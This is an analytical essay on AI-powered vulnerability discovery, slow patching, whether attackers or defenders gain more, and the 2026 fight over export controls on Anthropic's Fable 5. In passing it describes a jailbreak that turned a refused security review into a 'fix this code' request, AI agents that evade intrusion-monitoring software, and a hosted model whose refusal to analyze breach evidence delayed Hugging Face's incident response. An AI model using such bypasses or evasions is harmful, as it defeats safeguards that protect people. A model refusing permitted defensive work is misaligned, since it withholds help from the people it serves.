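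In April, Bruce Schneier and David Lie objected in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many false alarms Mythos produced before people filtered its output. This objection still applies, because the published rates cover only the findings that somebody has checked. Cisco, another early user, called the unreviewed output of such models "worthless." Somebody therefore has to check the results, but this doesn't refute Stamos's claim about bug finding, since human researchers also file false reports.

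### Where the delay lies

A flaw stops being dangerous only after four things have happened. Somebody finds it, somebody confirms it, the maintainers write a patch, and users install the patch. Stamos said in March that AI companies were sitting on thousands of bugs that they lacked the capacity to verify or patch, as Otto reported. Anthropic's public count of its findings in open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse, bears him out. These are the totals that Anthropic (2026) gave for November 2:

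| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The reported findings include 3,225 that Anthropic sent without outside review, so each row isn't simply a subset of the one above. Still, there are big delays in both review and patching. Outside firms have reviewed only a sixth of what the models found, and maintainers have patched about an eighth of what they received.

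In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), Schneier found it "weird" that almost none of the flaws had patches and called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. Anthropic had given some innocent explanations in May. It normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, many reports were recent, and some projects fix flaws without announcing it. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, or 14%. The November share, which covers flaws of every severity, is 12%. New reports keep the percentage down, but six months should have been enough for a temporary backlog to start clearing.

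The exact patch count is unreliable. When Garrity checked it about five months into the project, Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, but its detailed ledger showed only 202. He also found 18 that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. This might just be poor bookkeeping. Even the higher figure was only about 1.6% of the 26,153 findings Anthropic claimed at the time.

Companies fix flaws in their own code much faster than open-source projects do. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its Claude Security tool, its Opus 4.7 model helped patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the difference is largely because these companies were repairing their own software, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Some of those volunteers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

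Someone then has to install the patch. CISA keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, which are among the most urgent to fix. The median time to fully fix one has risen from 32 days to 43, according to Aspen Digital (2026). Even if AI had found and confirmed the mail server's flaw and written a patch in an afternoon, a company that took the median time would stay exposed for about six weeks.

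### Can AI write the patches?

Stamos told KQED that "the good news" was that AI can write patches too. But Stenberg's experience suggests that this speeds up a part of the job that was already quick. He told NPR that once his team agrees that something is a problem, fixing it is "not very hard and not very time consuming." The team spends more time working out whether the behavior is a mistake, whether anyone could exploit it, and whether some program relies on it.

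The November batch from Anthropic's scanner included suggested patches for many of the findings. A few were almost exactly right, but more often someone on the team had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the 41 real problems were still open when Stenberg wrote about them. A patch can also break working code, and Resilient Cyber's *You don't need a frontier model to find zero days* argues that the hard part of fixing a flaw is knowing that you haven't done so.

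AI might help with that last difficulty, and Cognition is right to aim at it by testing fixes on running copies of a customer's systems. But automated tests only catch the breakages somebody thought to test for, and a product launch isn't evidence that customers will trust the results enough to skip their own checks.

Because of the flood of reports, curl has since October 26 asked researchers to report all but the most serious vulnerabilities in public, before a fix exists, so that more people can help. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them. He saw no alternative, because every key maintainer was overloaded and the reports showed no sign of stopping.

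### Rebuilding the old software

Stamos suspects that patching flaws one at a time may never be enough. Each new generation of models could find hundreds more vulnerabilities in the same basic software, he told Otto, and code written in languages that aren't memory-safe may turn out not to be secure at all. In that case the industry would have to rebuild much of the software everyone relies on. He called this "a massive collective action problem" and said "nobody is doing that." Every company that uses curl would gain from a safer version, but each can wait for another to pay for it.

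The most familiar remedy is to use a memory-safe language. Cable cites estimates that this could prevent 60–70% of the vulnerabilities in products written in memory-unsafe languages. He also points to Android, where memory errors fell from 76% of the serious reported vulnerabilities in 2019 to 35% in 2022. The drop coincided with Google writing more of its new code in safer languages, without rewriting the whole system, though Google cautions that this doesn't prove the change in languages caused it.

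The benefit would be smaller at curl, where years of testing and built-in safeguards have already removed many memory errors. Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language would have prevented only 14 (17%) of curl's 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. But the severe flaw from September was a memory error, so that share understates the case for switching. Memory-safe languages are also not a complete defense. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a memory flaw in a program written in one, in a section where the programmer had switched off the protections.

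AI has made rewriting software cheap. In November somebody published a Rust version of curl that AI agents had produced in a few weeks, reportedly for $8,600. Stamos's "nobody is doing that" is therefore out of date, at least for curl. But Stenberg points out that the agents had the original code, excellent documentation and thousands of tests to work from. While they were translating, the original project fixed about 200 more bugs, and the copy has none of those fixes. A replacement would also need people to maintain it for decades, and Stenberg thinks it is better to keep repairing the existing program.

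According to Constantin, the rewriting tools Cognition is considering would produce containerized systems, in which programs are packaged with everything they need to run. These packages are easier to test and replace, so patches could be installed sooner after they're released. But a bank's thirty-year-old payment program is a much harder case than curl. It may have few tests, and the people who understood it may have retired, so the AI would have to guess which of its odd behaviors are mistakes and which ones the bank depends on.

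Machine-checked proofs offer the strongest guarantee. They show that a program has a certain property for every input the proof covers, and a separate program verifies each step. Stamos told Otto that old code might be insecure partly because its developers hadn't used formal methods such as these.

Proofs would suit Stamos's rebuilding problem well, because a proof rules out flaws that the next model would otherwise find. But each proof covers only some flaws. Proving that a program can't make a memory error, for instance, doesn't rule out flaws like the one in the invoice page, because someone first has to write down who may see what. Proofs may also have to be redone as the code changes. Curl alone accepts about 11 changes a day, and any of them could invalidate an earlier proof. AI may make the proofs easy to redo, but each project will still need someone to decide what to prove.

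## Who gains more from AI, attackers or defenders?

Since March 2026, Stamos has expected attackers to gain more from AI than defenders, at least for the next few years, in large part because patching is slow. In his 2026 interviews and articles, he calls the problems fixable, which is a weaker claim than saying defenders will end up ahead.

### Why he changed his mind

In 2023 Stamos thought security vendors' decade of work on AI might have put defenders ahead, but only briefly. "Ultimately, speed kills in cyber," he wrote, and AI could help attackers move faster.

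By March 2026, Stamos could point out that AI was finding flaws far faster than anyone could patch them, and he thought this ability would soon spread. He told Otto that once Chinese open-weight models matched the American models of the day, "every 19-year-old in St. Petersburg" would be as capable as an elite vulnerability researcher.

Stamos told KQED in April that he estimated defenders had six to twelve months to fix flaws before attackers could run equally good models without leaving logs.

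In September, Stamos said that schools and small banks couldn't afford the best models, while attackers would run open-weight ones on cheap hardware for almost nothing, Constantin reports. By November, after a month of serious break-ins, he expected a "dark age." According to Le Fil IA, he compared the situation to the 1990s, when a constantly connected world was new and people hadn't yet worked out how to secure it. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because he still thought American security was bleak in 2023.

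Other veterans agreed with him about the near term. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security firm Mandiant, told Otto in March that he saw "a perfect storm for offense over the next year or two." He argued that one attacker can create work for millions of defenders, and that AI agents add to that advantage because they work on hundreds of things at once. Mandia's new company, Armadin, builds AI agents that break into networks, so he has seen this firsthand but also profits from the alarm. Frazier and Withers (2025) had already discussed on the podcast *Scaling Laws* how frontier models shift the balance toward attackers. Withers is a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

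### Turning a flaw into an attack

An attacker needs more than a flaw to get in. In the mail server example, an overlong file name might only crash the program, which would be a proof of concept, a demonstration that the flaw is real. To take control of the server, an attacker also has to choose bytes that run the right commands and get past modern processors' protections against this trick.

In March, Stamos thought AI was much better at the first job than the second. He told Otto that it might produce sophisticated exploits on demand in six months or a year. He thought it might match EternalBlue within a year. The US National Security Agency developed that exploit, which leaked in 2017 and was then used by WannaCry.

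Stamos was too cautious about the most capable models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about two weeks later. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that he said in June that this model and its successor, Mythos 5, could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous attacks. But Anthropic let only selected organizations use them, so most attackers still needed another way to do this. Risky Business cites an evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January, was competitive on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws.

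When attackers build exploits faster, defenders are exposed for longer even if they patch as quickly as before. Suppose a company takes 43 days to install a patch, the median for flaws that attackers already exploit, and attackers need 30 days after the patch's release to build an exploit. The company is exposed for 13 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the company is exposed for 42 days. To get back to 13 days, it would have to install the patch within 14 days, about three times as fast as before.

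This seems to be the idea behind Stamos's slogan from September, "Patch Tuesday will lead to Ransom Wednesday." Microsoft releases its patches each month on Patch Tuesday. Attackers can then compare the patched program with the old one to see what the patch fixed.

### One gap against one patch

Security people often say that a defender has to cover every gap while an attacker needs only one. AI seems to make this worse, since it can look for that gap all day. *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (Ellis, 2026) describes an attacker whose AI tries exploits on tens of thousands of targets during lunch, and contrasts this with an airport that still runs a Windows XP machine because a program on it has a very old dependency. Unlike the attacker's AI, a defender may need a committee's approval for every change.

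But a single patch can protect every user of a program, and this favors whoever searches first. Suppose the mail program has 100 flaws, and its maker uses a strong model to find and fix 90. Attackers then search the new version with a weaker model that can find half of all flaws. If the weaker model finds only flaws that the stronger one also finds, the attackers find nothing. If the two models' findings are unrelated, the attackers find about five of the remaining 10. Real models are probably somewhere in between, and new scans of curl keep turning up old flaws. Searching first therefore helps defenders, but it won't remove every flaw.

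Defenders get another advantage after the break-in, because the intruder still has several steps to go and a mistake at any of them can expose the attack. If defenders have a 30% chance of noticing each of five steps, they catch 83% of intruders before the end.

However, this assumes the chances are independent. An agent that has learned to fool the monitoring software on computers at one step can probably fool it at the next. Mandia says AI agents like his company's can evade this software in under an hour, and can slow down to human speed to avoid tools that look for rapid activity.

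### Who can afford the models?

If attackers can run open-weight models for almost nothing, so can a school district, which weakens Stamos's argument about cost. He could reply that defenders need better models because they have to find flaws before attackers do, or that a school has nobody to run any model. The second reply is more convincing, but it's about a lack of staff, not the price of frontier models.

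Attackers have costs too. In April, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* noted that some companies, and even some attackers, can't afford to run the strongest models. An open-weight model avoids the developer's fees but still needs hardware and many runs. But Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost less than $20,000, while the gangs in Stamos's testimony demanded tens of millions. Unlike a school, a gang can earn back what it spends on finding a flaw.

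A school can rely on the makers of its browsers and mail programs to search most of its software for vulnerabilities. When Mozilla searches Firefox, every school that installs the update benefits. The cost argument is much stronger for a bank with its own thirty-year-old payment program, because the bank has to search that program itself.

Cheaper models may also be enough for part of the work. Resilient Cyber reports that small open models matched those of the frontier labs on basic security reasoning in research by Aisle, the company that found curl's 25-year-old flaw. Aisle concluded that the system around the model matters more than the model. Aisle has an interest in that conclusion because it built such a system, but the university's alert companion also did useful work with a small model.

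Defenders sometimes need open-weight models because hosted ones can refuse to help. During a July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, its main hosted model refused to analyze the evidence, which delayed the response, according to Cisco's threat research group, Talos. Stamos mostly describes open-weight models as a danger, but one could have helped Hugging Face in this case.

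### The fight over Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards against misuse for hacking, and the more powerful Mythos 5 to the roughly 200 members of Project Glasswing. Three days later, the company announced that the US government had ordered it to keep both models from foreign nationals inside or outside the US. Anthropic blocked all its customers, saying this was the only way to be sure of complying, SC Media reports.

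The government cited national security and a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that Amazon researchers had found. Fable refused to review some code for security problems but complied when the researchers asked it to fix the code instead (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). The administration was reportedly also worried about Chinese access to Mythos.

Stamos organized an open letter asking the government to lift the order. The letter had over 40 signatures on the evening of June 14 and nearly 150 by June 16. The signers included the security chiefs of Zoom and Sophos.

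The letter argued that the jailbreak only let people review and repair code, which is defensive work, and that other models could do the same, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Chinese model Kimi 2.7. By this reasoning, the order took a good tool away from defenders and did little to stop attackers. Stamos told Axios that Fable could write proofs of concept, but that nobody could give it the whole Linux kernel and have it find every security bug.

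Zack Korman, the cofounder of an AI security startup, objected that the letter's statements "contradict each other." If other models are just as good, defenders lose little when one disappears. He added that most defenders couldn't use Mythos anyway. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who opposed the order, accused some signers of playing down abilities they had earlier described as a threat. These criticisms are fair, and the letter's argument was also weaker for Mythos 5, which Stamos himself said could carry out complete attacks.

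His argument about precedent is better. "They've set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research," he said in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. A model has to recognize a flaw to fix it, so a government that bans a model for recognizing flaws would have to ban every good programming model. Katie Moussouris, a signer who had seen Amazon's findings, said any remedy would make the model less useful to defenders.

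The Commerce Department lifted the order on June 30, less than three weeks after it took effect, and Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to steps that would limit abuse of Fable's hacking abilities. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). The administration got concessions before lifting the order, and it isn't clear how much the letter contributed to the decision.

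The letter follows from Stamos's 2023 testimony, in which he told Congress not to treat a few American companies as chokepoints, partly because his own Stanford students were creating AI models for class. But the race he describes against open-weight models makes sense only if a few companies do have something that attackers can't get for six to twelve months. A chokepoint that works for a few months is useful if defenders get access first. The two positions are consistent if he objects mainly to controls that also keep defenders out.

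### How his forecasts fared in the fall

Stamos's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the best models has held up well. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months, the low end of his range, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Uren (2026) had argued in June that the gap had closed, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. Epoch AI's figure means that by October anyone could download a model about as good as the best ones of March or April, when Stamos warned about 19-year-olds in St. Petersburg.

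The attacks increased at about the same time. On November 24 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Some attackers used cheap open models, as Stamos had predicted. Others bought access to models from illicit resellers. This suggests logs deter criminals less than he thought, since the logs may lead to someone else's account.

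Stamos himself described October as a month of almost constant break-ins. According to Le Fil IA's machine-written summary, attackers in one case broke into Fireworks, an AI service provider, and stole keys that got them into Cursor, which makes a coding tool. A malicious add-on then went out to about 5,000 companies. Faster patching probably wouldn't have protected those companies, because the add-on came through a supplier they trusted.

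That month's flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of websites, are a better test of "Ransom Wednesday" because the dates are public. Several groups had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find two critical flaws, and they planned to release the patch before announcing them. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *The Hackening*, someone broke the agreement more than six hours early. The patches came out on October 21. A day later, Schneier (2026) warned that an exploit requiring no login already existed and that only updating PHP would make a server safe.

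There was a working exploit within a day, but no wave of attacks in the first five days. By October 26 attackers had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). If the slogan were literally true, a wave of ransom demands should have followed almost at once. Part of the reason it didn't may be that defenders took these flaws unusually seriously, and few other flaws will get that much attention. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation even limited access to their sites for a time, as TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports.

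Dan Lorenc, who released fixed versions early, says his team found the flaw independently the same night that one of the original researchers told them something was coming in PHP. An attacker who heard the same rumor could perhaps have found it too, and ransomware attacks could then begin before a patch is released.

### Are ordinary precautions enough?

Johnson (2026) reports in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* that some experts think the alarm is excessive and that familiar security measures and policies can largely control the threat. MalwareTech notes that automated attacks date back at least to 1988, when a student released the Morris worm, and argues that preventing break-ins works better than reacting to them with AI. The UK agency's findings support this side. It said the AI-assisted attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good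 security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

Stamos could accept all of that and still expect a dark age, because many organizations don't follow good practice. Cheaper attacks also let criminals target victims that used to be too small. A skilled criminal probably wouldn't spend a week breaking into a rural school district, but if an AI agent can do it overnight for a few dollars, the district becomes worth attacking.

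The two sides differ more about what to do. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, called for a "global surge" in AI-powered defense during a narrow "defenders' window" (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense*). Cable and Ramaswami wrote in October that the next 6–12 months would be the most consequential in the history of cybersecurity. They all have AI to sell, but they are probably right about software makers like Mozilla, because a better model finds flaws that ordinary precautions would leave in place. A school district can't use the window that way, and would do better to take MalwareTech's advice and spend its money on updates and on isolating its important servers before buying any AI.
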